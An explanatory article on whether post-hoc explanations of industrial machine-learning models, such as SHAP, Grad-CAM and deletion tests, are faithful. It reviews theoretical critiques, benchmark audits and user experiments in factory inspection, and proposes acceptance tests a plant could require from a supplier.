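A controller might turn a valve according to a manual switch and a sensor. It always makes one turn when the switch is on; otherwise, what it does depends on the sensor.

| Switch | Sensor | Turns of the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Low | −0.5 |
| Off | High | 1.5 |
| On | Low | 1 |
| On | High | 1 |

One day the switch is on, the sensor is high, and the valve makes one turn. The sensor could not have made a difference. But by the standard definition, the switch's Shapley value is 0 and the sensor's is 0.25.

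The valve is an illustration, but the numbers come from *The Explanation Game* by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025). By definition, SHAP averages the output over every value the unknown inputs could take. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if only the switch is known to be on, 1.25 if only the sensor is known to be high, and 1 if both are known. Revealing the switch adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0. Revealing the sensor adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is 0.25.

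The averages include rows in which the switch was off, although it was on that day. Marques-Silva and colleagues explain that a model's outputs in such cases can make the Shapley values almost anything without changing the decision being examined. A fixed baseline of "off" and "low" doesn't help here, because it gives the switch 0.5 and the sensor 1.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) began this line of criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sets of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other inputs take. No input can be removed from such a set without losing the guarantee. An input is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of these sets. For the valve, the only such set contains just the switch, so the sensor is irrelevant.

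*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs, an irrelevant input can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Marques-Silva and colleagues have since found similar failures in models with continuous inputs and outputs. Their proofs generally treat the inputs as independent and all values as equally likely. In some examples, the researchers chose the outputs so that the relevant inputs would have Shapley values of exactly zero. The examples prove that the failure is possible, but they give little indication of how often it affects models trained on plant data.

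One objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them is not an error. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) respond in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that nobody needs to change an irrelevant input to alter a prediction. If changing a group of inputs can alter it, changing only the relevant ones in that group can too. This reply is persuasive for accident investigation, because an investigator who followed the Shapley values would examine the sensor and ignore the switch. The objection is still right about the arithmetic, since the values 0 and 0.25 add up to the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average of 0.75, but few investigators would ask about that difference.

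In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) therefore keep Shapley's formula but change the value it divides among the inputs. In their version, a set of inputs is worth 1 if holding those inputs at their current values guarantees the output, and 0 otherwise. The switch then gets a score of 1 and the sensor gets 0.

In the toy pump model, the alarm sounds only when temperature and vibration are both high. The repaired values are ½ for each reading instead of 7 and 5 points, so temperature's share can't be mistaken for a score above the alarm threshold. But if the alarm sounded when *either* reading was high, the values would also be ½ each on a night when both were high, so they don't show which rule the alarm follows. A plant would learn more by asking for the sets of readings used to compute the values, because the first rule gives one set containing both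 readings and the second gives two sets of one reading each.

Such guarantees may not be available for a large network. To prove that a set of inputs guarantees an output, a program has to show that no combination of the other inputs would change it, which is often impractical. nuSHAP, a tool from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, checks only a sample of inputs, so its guarantee holds only for that sample. Their paper *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) compares nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The average was 0.84 on a dataset with four inputs and practically zero on images of handwritten digits. They want scientists to reassess the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. That seems reasonable where a conclusion depends on the ranking alone, although a disagreement between two tools does not show how many conclusions were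 wrong.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfectly faithful explanation applies to only one model. Suppose temperature and vibration are high together in some of the plant's records and normal together in all the others. The models 12t and 12v give identical scores for every record, so no test on those records can show which is better. Yet faithful explanations would attribute the first model's scores entirely to temperature and the second's entirely to vibration. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

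Which of these models the plant gets may depend on chance, because even rounding can give two training runs on the same data different weights.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about this situation, and the proof has been checked by the computer program Lean. When inputs are strongly correlated and equally good models rely on different ones, no ranking of the inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, which is different from completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The proof takes four lines and can be illustrated with the pump. A faithful ranking puts temperature above vibration for the model 12t and below it for 12v, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both models. Ranking the two inputs as tied isn't an option either, because the ranking would then be incomplete.

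How unevenly an explanation splits credit between two correlated inputs depends on the type of model. For boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another, the theoretical ratio between the two attributions is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. At ρ = 0.9, one input gets about five times the credit of the other. For lasso regression, which tends to drop redundant inputs, the ratio is infinite.

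A plant can escape the contradiction by giving up one of the three properties. If it retrains the model many times and averages the attributions, temperature and vibration get about 6 points each. This result is stable, but it may not describe the model that raised the alarm. To investigate last night's alarm, the plant needs an explanation that is faithful to that model, even if a retrained model would have a different one. The average is more useful for deciding which sensors to buy for next year's system, because nobody knows yet which model that system will use.

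### From the model to the machine

Suppose a pump model predicts bearing failures perfectly, and an explanation of the model is perfectly faithful. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that the explanation still need not describe how bearings fail.

Their argument is philosophical rather than mathematical. People judge a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happened, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests the model's workings against the causes of the failures, so better scores on both cannot show that the workings match those causes.

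For example, mechanics may put extra grease on a bearing when they hear it grinding. A model could then predict failures accurately from the amount of grease used, and a faithful explanation would name grease as the main factor. A manager who concluded that grease ruins bearings, and rationed it, would cause more failures. The model would also stop being accurate, because the rationing would break the pattern it relied on.

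Oh and Jin accept, for predictions only, some philosophers' reply that a reliable record is enough to justify belief. If the grease model has been right for years, the plant has good reason to inspect a bearing when the alarm sounds. But they argue that claims about causes need evidence from outside the model, such as established theory or an experiment on the system itself.

Oh and Jin wrote about models used for scientific discovery, and factories are often better placed to obtain that evidence. Engineers already know a good deal about friction, and a mechanic can open the housing. The explanation then serves as a hypothesis, which Oh and Jin consider a legitimate use. The same reasoning applies to the reviewer in the draft Annex 22. SHAP might correctly show that a camera relied on a dark line in the glass, but the reviewer's knowledge of vials justifies treating the line as a crack.

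Some questions can be answered without using the model to draw conclusions about the machine. If plant staff only want to know why the software sounded the alarm, a faithful explanation of the software is enough.

### Explanations from a party to the dispute

The mathematical results above assume that whoever calculated the explanation did so honestly. After a costly false alarm, that person may work for the supplier, who could have to pay for the lost production. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues addressed explanations from interested parties in 2022. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite that work in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, among the evidence that such explanations can be made to mislead. They regard this as a risk inherent in post-hoc explanation, not just a rare form of attack.

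An engineer debugging the company's own model wants to find the fault and loses time if the explanation is wrong. A supplier defending a claim has an incentive to choose an explanation that supports it. The plant may be unable to prove that explanation wrong, because several different explanations of the same decision can be defensible. A reasonable-looking chart is therefore weak evidence in a dispute, even if the supplier used a respected method.

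Court-ordered disclosure does not fully solve this, because the supplier prepares the presentation. An independent expert who could run the model on the recorded readings would help an injured mechanic more. The plant could secure similar access in its supply contract and agree with the supplier on the explanation method and its settings before anything goes wrong.

### What the theorems leave untouched

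These results show that explanations can fail, but most of them don't show how often. The models 12t and 12v are extreme, and the valve controller is hypothetical. A network trained on real bearings might respond smoothly to vibration. SHAP could then be a good guide to the effects of small changes, even though no theorem guarantees it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that for a model known to be linear, all the methods they compared recover its behavior exactly. For other models, how well the methods work has to be measured.

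The theorems also don't weaken the evidence from replaying a decision with altered readings, because that evidence comes from the model itself rather than a summary of it. A method can also be useful for finding faults without a guarantee. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME, which had no guarantee at the time, to find that their classifier relied on message headers.

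## Tests of explanation methods against a known answer

To measure how faithful an explanation is, an engineer has to compare it with what the model computed. This is easy for the toy pump model because its formula fits on one line. Nobody has a readable account of how a network with 17,089 weights and constants computes its output, and an engineer who had one would not need a post-hoc explanation.

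Many industrial studies check explanations by eye. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, applied Grad-CAM, SHAP and other methods to models for inspecting castings and metal surfaces and for monitoring machine sounds. They concluded that the explanations matched physically meaningful defects and faults, but did not set out to measure the match. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes the same visual checking for rotating machinery. An attribution map has no theoretical value to compare it with, so an expert usually looks at it and decides whether it makes sense. This tests only whether the explanation is plausible, so a heatmap that lies over a crack can convince an inspector even if the network reacted to the lighting.

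To test an explanation method when the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can simulate a process whose causes they know, plant a fault or a misleading cue in the data, or delete the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

### A simulated steel furnace

Kantz and colleagues, some of whom work for the steelmaker voestalpine, simulated an electric arc furnace. They varied inputs such as the power of the arc and the rates at which carbon and oxygen enter, and recorded the carbon content of the steel. Because the simulated furnace consists of equations, software could calculate exactly how fast the carbon content changes with each input, and these sensitivities served as the known answer for the test.

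About a week of simulation produced roughly 10,000 samples. The researchers trained models on 90% of them, explained the models' predictions for the rest, and repeated this 50 times with different splits. They also added increasing amounts of noise to the training data to see how much would make the explanations fail.

To score an explanation, they multiplied the number it assigned to each input by the input's value, then rescaled the results so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. They did the same with the true sensitivities and subtracted the average squared difference between the two sets from 1. Suppose the rescaled values for three inputs are 1, 0.5 and 0 for the truth, and 1, 0 and 0.5 for the explanation. The squared differences are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the score is 0.83. A perfect explanation scores 1, and tests with random data scored about 0.55.

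Two methods estimated the true sensitivities well as long as the model was accurate. One averages the model's gradient over ten similar samples, and the other averages the local effect of varying one input among similar samples. A single gradient was often not enough for a good estimate. LIME and SHAP did not recover the true sensitivities, even on a simple test formula without noise.

Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their score favors methods that estimate effects, and that this partly accounts for the low scores of LIME and SHAP, which estimate contributions. The result therefore doesn't show that SHAP described the models wrongly. If carbon injection is at its average rate, SHAP will give it a contribution of about zero, although raising the rate would change the steel. The score counts that near-zero contribution as an error. It also multiplies SHAP's numbers by the input values,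 which makes little sense because those numbers are already in units of the output.

The answer key also describes the furnace rather than the model, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a bad model would get a low score. This is probably one reason the scores fell as noise made the models less accurate.

### Planted faults

SHAP has done better in some tests on simulated machine faults. *CS-SHAP* (2025) used simulated vibration signals in which each of two faults had its own component and the two also shared one. SHAP correctly gave the first fault's component a positive value for that fault and a negative value for the other classes. How much the explanation revealed depended on how the researchers represented the signal. A damaged bearing rings at a high frequency, and the ringing swells and fades at a second frequency as the damage passes under load. Only the paper's new representation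 showed both frequencies clearly.

Recordings of real machines don't come with a known correct explanation. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) uses simulated signals whose fault logic is completely known, but for a well-known set of bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University, the researchers first had to work out what characterized each fault. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) uses breakers with known faults, such as a worn damper, which makes the vibration stronger, or an overtightened spring, which makes it die away sooner. Before looking at the attributions, the researchers subtracted the healthy vibration picture from the faulty one. An expert can compare an attribution with the resulting differences, but the model may use only some of them.

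Baer, Grau and colleagues found signs of this problem in a very simple setting (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025). They generated noisy signals of 150 time steps and hid one pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, in each. The two classes differed only in the pattern's strength or length. The researchers trained two kinds of network to tell the classes apart and explained the results with gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input and records how the output changes.

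They then scored every explanation twice. One score measured how well the highlighted steps matched the location of the hidden pattern. The other measured how much more the model's confidence fell when they replaced the highest-ranked steps than when they replaced the lowest-ranked ones. The two scores correlated only weakly, and the class with the better explanations often differed between them.

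One possible reason is that a network can recognize a 60-step wave from a few of its peaks. An explanation that highlights only those peaks is faithful to the model but misses most of the planted pattern. So comparing an explanation with the planted pattern tests its faithfulness only if someone has checked that the model uses the whole pattern.

### Deleting what the explanation highlights

The deletion test needs no planted answer. If an explanation ranks the inputs correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should quickly lower the model's confidence in its decision. Suppose two explanations of the same decision give these results:

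| Share of inputs removed | Confidence with explanation A | Confidence with explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve of confidence against the share removed, so lower is better. Here it is 0.25 for A and 0.60 for B. Many studies add an insertion score, where higher is better. They compute it by starting from an empty input and adding the top-ranked parts first.

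*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) uses the deletion score to audit heatmaps for semiconductor wafers. A wafer map shows which chips on a round slice of silicon passed testing and which failed, and the pattern of failures can help engineers find the faulty production step. The researchers divided 172,950 labeled maps in nine classes into training, validation and test sets. They trained four types of network three times each and scored the heatmaps on a sample of 594 test maps for each network type.

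Two of the networks, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, are convolutional. The other two are transformers, which use numbers called attention weights to exchange information between patches of the image. The researchers explained ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all twelve layers to estimate how much each patch contributed. They used Grad-CAM for the other three networks.

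ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout had an average deletion score of 0.211. The other pairs scored 0.432 (Swin-Tiny), 0.495 (ResNet18+CBAM) and 0.525 (DenseNet121). The following table gives results from one training run of each network, including some control tests:

| Network and method | Pixels blanked | Pixels blanked in random order | Pixels blurred | RISE, pixels blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
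| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

The comparison with a random ranking of the pixels matters most for a plant. Grad-CAM's ranking was about as good as a random one for the two convolutional networks, although these were the most accurate classifiers. For ResNet18+CBAM, the heatmaps for every class of defect had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner. An inspector who saw only one of these heatmaps, over a wafer with a defect in that corner, would have found it convincing.

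ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four networks, so its good result might only reflect that weaker models are easier to explain. Jia and colleagues tested this on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, and the ranking stayed the same. When they applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, its deletion score rose to 0.492, about the level of a random order. The good result therefore came at least partly from the explanation method.

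The last column of the table comes from RISE, a method that works with any model. It covers the image with 4,000 random masks, records the model's confidence under each one, and gives high values to areas that were visible when confidence was high. RISE beat all the other methods on the wafer maps. The deletion test favors RISE, though, because both work by blanking pixels.

When the researchers blurred the deleted pixels instead of blanking them, ResNet18+CBAM moved from third place to first and ViT-Tiny from first to third. Neither kind of deletion shows what the wafer would have looked like without the defect. Blanking sets a chip to the value for "outside the wafer", which produces wafers with holes, unlike any the networks saw in training. Blurring may leave a smeared defect that the network can still recognize. Changing failed chips to passed ones might better show what an engineer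 wants to know. Jia and colleagues conclude that a deletion score applies only to a particular combination of model, explanation method and type of deletion. A plant can learn little from a supplier's score without knowing how the pixels were deleted.

Results from wafers may not carry over to other products either. Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on photographs from a public collection covering 15 categories, such as leather, metal nuts and transistors, with one training run per network. Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM now had the best deletion score, 0.413, while RISE scored 0.886 on the same network. A black patch on a photographed product may itself look like a defect, which would keep the network's confidence high. Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny had the worst score of the four original pairs, 0.770, but its heatmaps overlapped most with the defects people had marked. A heatmap can therefore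 highlight the defect and still be a poor guide to the network's decision. This also limits what can be concluded from HVM Catapult's fabric test, which compared highlighted regions with the actual flaws.

### Remaining life and other time series

The same approach works for sensor readings. In *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used simulated engine data from NASA to test explanations of models that predict how many more operating cycles an aircraft engine will last. They replaced the 20% of readings that each explanation method ranked highest with the average for each sensor. This changed the predicted life by an average of about 35 cycles when the ranking came from integrated gradients or occlusion, but only 13 when it came from attention weights.

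This is a fairly good result for integrated gradients and occlusion, because the model's typical error was about 16 cycles. Occlusion did at least as well on two harder datasets with six operating conditions, where the shifts were 61 and 52 cycles. But Nguyen and colleagues did not compare these shifts with the effect of deleting random readings. The attention weights also came from a different type of network than the other explanations, which may explain part of the gap.

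Their other two tests measured how stable the explanations were, and the results were very different. When the researchers added a little noise to the readings, all three methods ranked the inputs almost exactly as before, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 means an identical ranking). When they retrained the network from a different random start, the correlation was only 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 0.98, but it would not show that an explanation is faithful, because attention weights scored just as high. Buyers would also not learn from it how much the explanation depends on the training run.

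A good average can also hide bad individual explanations, so a plant manager who wants to know why one alarm went off can't rely on it. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports a deletion test on 30 sales series that compares attributions with a random order. The attributions clearly did better on average, but their advantage varied so much that its standard deviation was about as large as its mean.

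### Sanity checks

An earlier, much less demanding test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer. This destroys everything the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change completely. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorize the wrong labels, and compared its heatmaps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

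Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Such a heatmap could easily fool an inspector, because a crack has sharp edges and is where the inspector expects the network to look.

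For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. The heatmap of a bird still looked like the bird after they had randomized much of the network, because the method multiplies by the input, which leaves the image visible. When they distinguished pixels that counted for the decision from those that counted against it, the similarity disappeared almost immediately.

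Later research has revised some of these verdicts. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images composed of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different heatmap for a random network. The paper concluded that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the images. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, still includes the test and several later studies of it.

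Work from 2026 has refined the check and shown that it is still needed. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), on models of the earth's weather and climate, adds control comparisons of random networks' explanations with each other and with the input. These show how much similarity to expect from a network that has learned nothing. Integrated gradients did well. By contrast, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the heatmaps of a new method, SplitLRP, stayed almost identical after its developers randomized the last three layers of an image network. They used the check only as a supplement because of its known shortcomings.

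Sarpong and Commey consider such checks necessary but not sufficient. A heatmap can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the image. The wafer audit, where Grad-CAM ranked pixels no better than chance for two networks, supports their view, since Grad-CAM had passed the checks in 2018.

### Cues that nobody suspected

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to discover that a text classifier relied on message headers. Such discoveries are a popular argument for post-hoc explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this argument in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In each case they added a meaningless cue (a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

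They also verified that the networks used the cue by adding it to images that had none and keeping only networks that switched their prediction to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained sound networks that did so less than 10% of the time.

Feature attribution usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the network relied on it. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the heatmap and an ideal one that marked only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. The researchers treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. All the attribution methods did poorly with the blurred background.

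The methods also raised false alarms. When the researchers tested a sound network that did not use the tag on images containing it, the heatmaps still had similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal heatmap for a faulty network. The wafer audit may contain an industrial example. Its ResNet18+CBAM heatmaps could lead an engineer to suspect that the network relied on something in the upper left corner of every image, but blanking the top-ranked 10% of pixels lowered the network's confidence by only about 0.05.

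An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the explanations gave no clear warning in that case. For three of the four attribution methods, the heatmaps from faulty and sound networks were only weakly similar. But an engineer rarely has a sound network for comparison, and the difference does not reveal that a tag caused it. In an experiment with 200 people, participants who had not been warned about such cues did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever type of explanation they saw.

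*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a less negative conclusion, that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. Ribeiro's discovery is compatible with both papers, because the header words were visible in the messages that LIME explained. These methods will therefore probably be more useful to a plant that first lists what might mislead its model, such as batch labels, the choice of camera or the time of day, and then examines inputs that contain those cues. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and left open whether their findings apply to sensor data. *xaitimesynth* (2026) presents free software that could help answer that question by generating time series with a planted feature and recording where it is.

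### When methods disagree

If one method attributes a prediction mainly to temperature and another to vibration, plant staff have to choose between them. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The interviewees expected the numbers to differ, and counted it as disagreement when the methods gave different top features, ranked features differently or assigned opposite signs to the same feature.

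The researchers then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, borrowers, news articles and photographs, and found that the amount of disagreement varied widely. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked regions of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between integrated gradients and a smoothed gradient was 0.001.

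Some of this disagreement is harmless. On the data about defendants, the plain gradient agreed well with the smoothed gradient, and integrated gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair estimates effects and the second estimates contributions, so an engineer can settle this kind of disagreement by deciding which of the two they need.

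Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favorite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree. This makes the explanations easier to use, but two methods that agree can both be wrong, so a plant would still need to test them.

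*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, supports the finding that no method is best everywhere. It concludes that the best choice depends on the data, the time available and the kind of explanation the user needs. Baer and colleagues and the wafer audit also show that the tests themselves can disagree. If the choice between blanking and blurring can change which method ranks first, a supplier can choose the test as well as the explanation.

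### An acceptance test for a plant

A plant can prevent this by agreeing on the tests before it buys the system. Jia and colleagues recommend first deciding what the explanation is for, then measuring the model's accuracy, and only then testing the heatmaps against a random order, RISE and a second type of deletion. Nguyen and colleagues want engineers to file the model's accuracy, a deletion curve and the agreement between retrained models alongside each explanation. For the pump alarm, a plant could combine their advice with the older checks:

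| Test | What the plant or supplier does | Warning sign | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace the 20 top-ranked of the 200 readings in each of 50 recorded alarms, then 20 random ones | The score falls no further than with random readings | A model that accepts altered readings |
| Random weights | Explain the same alarms after scrambling the network's weights | The explanation hardly changes | The model file |
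| Planted cue | Add a small pulse to every failure record, train a copy of the model, and confirm that the copy reacts to the pulse | The explanation misses the pulse, or highlights it in a model that ignores it | Training data and the supplier's help |
| Retraining | Train the model several times and compare the explanations | The top-ranked sensor changes from one copy to the next | Training data and the supplier's help |

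The deletion test should replace the deleted readings in two ways, for instance with typical readings from a healthy pump under the same load and with values interpolated from neighboring readings. If the two lead to opposite conclusions, the plant can't yet trust the explanation. The test should also include a second explanation method as a reference, such as occlusion or RISE. The few thousand extra runs this requires take very little time on a small network.

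A method that fails the retraining test, unlike one that fails the other tests, may still explain each retrained copy of the model faithfully, because equally accurate models can rely on different sensors. The plant could then use the explanations to investigate the software but not the bearing.

The plant has to set the pass mark itself, and should look at individual alarms as well as the average. Suppose the explanation method beats a random choice of readings in 32 of 50 alarms. A worthless method would do at least that well only about 3% of the time, so this one very probably works to some extent. But in the other 18 alarms it did no better than the random choice, and the operator could not have told from the explanations which alarms those were.

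The tests also have to be repeated when the supplier changes the model. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger image models do not reliably give better explanations, so an upgrade that makes the camera more accurate could make its heatmaps worse. A plant with a locked controller may be able to repeat the deletion test on its own, but it needs the supplier's help with the other three, so the contract needs a clause requiring that help.

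## Experiments with inspectors and other users

A heatmap can pass every acceptance test a plant sets and still be useless to the person who looks at it. Researchers test whether explanations help people by having participants work with the same AI with and without explanations and comparing the results. Depending on the study, they measure whether people make better decisions, understand what the model does, or show calibrated reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

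An explanation can improve users' decisions, the calibration of their reliance on the model, or their understanding of it without improving the other two. Suppose a pump alarm is right 80% of the time, and an operator obeys a random half of the alarms. The operator then makes the right choice in 50% of cases. If a persuasive chart next to each alarm leads the operator to obey all of them, that share rises to 80%, although the operator is no better at telling a false alarm from a real one. Another operator might catch every false alarm by feeling the pump housing. That operator's reliance is perfectly calibrated but takes no knowledge of the model.

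Most experiments measure users' decisions or their reliance on the system. Only their understanding of the system is directly relevant to accountability, because someone who has to explain an alarm needs to know what set it off.

### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. The participants were all 56 available workers on one shift, and they knew the products. Each worker inspected pictures of 200 printed circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing or backward component. The workers had 35 minutes and a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

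An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI suspected a defect. The researchers excluded eight people, six of whom had run out of time. The remaining 48 workers, 22 without heatmaps and 26 with them, made 9,600 assessments.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved everything would score only 50%, even though 86% of the boards were good. The AI alone approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

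In a parallel study, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw an AI's score, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
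| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

At Siemens, heatmaps helped on all four measures. Workers with heatmaps found an average of 26 defective boards, compared with 23 for those without, and still took about five seconds per board. Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI would have done on its own, whereas 19 of the 26 workers with heatmaps did better than the AI. Five of the six people who ran out of time had no heatmaps, but this hardly affects the result. With all 56 participants included, the gain in balanced accuracy is 8.1 percentage points instead of 7.7.

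The figures for overruling the AI are less certain because it was wrong about only five boards, and five different mistakes might have given a different result. Workers without heatmaps accepted its mistakes 15 times out of 110, and workers with heatmaps did so 4 times out of 130.

The radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy improved because the AI was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. They were no better at recognizing the AI's errors, and possibly worse, though this comparison rests on only five wrong predictions.

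### Explaining the model or pointing to the defect

Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare an explanation with what they already know. But heatmaps may help simply by showing people where to look. A circuit board holds many small parts, and a colored patch over an empty socket saves the worker from searching the whole board.

The Siemens experiment can't separate these two effects because its AI based both the score and the heatmap on a comparison of each picture with pictures of faultless boards. The score measured how similar they were, and the heatmap colored the areas that differed. A heatmap that marked the defect was therefore also a fair account of the score. The same can't be assumed of Grad-CAM on a neural network, given its results in the wafer audit.

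A follow-up with laypeople suggests that much of the heatmap's benefit comes from showing people where to look. Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit board task to 430 people from Amazon MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without any AI, 81.4% with the score and 87.6% with the score and heatmap. Heatmaps helped laypeople almost as much as they helped workers with an average of 14 years' experience. If the benefit came mainly from comparing the explanation with expert knowledge, laypeople should have gained much less.

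Stronger evidence comes from two experiments that did not use an actual model. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) simulated inspection in a chocolate factory, with 30 participants in each experiment. Each picture showed a mold of 81 chocolate bars, at most one of which had a small fault. Participants first read a message that machine learning had classified the chocolate as faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to look at the mold and decide for themselves. In half of the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty".

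No AI was involved. The researchers wrote the verdicts and placed the boxes by hand, so that they could control how often each was wrong. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, including hairs, air bubbles and scratches. The second used only fractures, which had been the hardest to spot. The table shows how often participants made the wrong decision:

| Simulated AI's verdict and highlight | Share of pictures | Experiment 1, no box | Experiment 1, box | Experiment 2, no box | Experiment 2, box |
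|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly "faulty", box on the fault | 47% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Rightly "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Wrongly "okay", so no box | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Rightly "okay", so no box | 23% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Wrongly "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Across all pictures, the boxes cut errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Participants also decided faster. They can't have gained any insight into a model, because there was no model. The benefit at Siemens may have arisen the same way, although the workers there could also have learned something about their AI.

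### Highlights in the wrong place

The boxes did clear harm in one situation, when the verdict "faulty" was right but the box surrounded an intact bar. In the second experiment, participants in this situation wrongly approved 54.1% of the faulty molds, compared with 29.3% when they saw the same verdict without a box.

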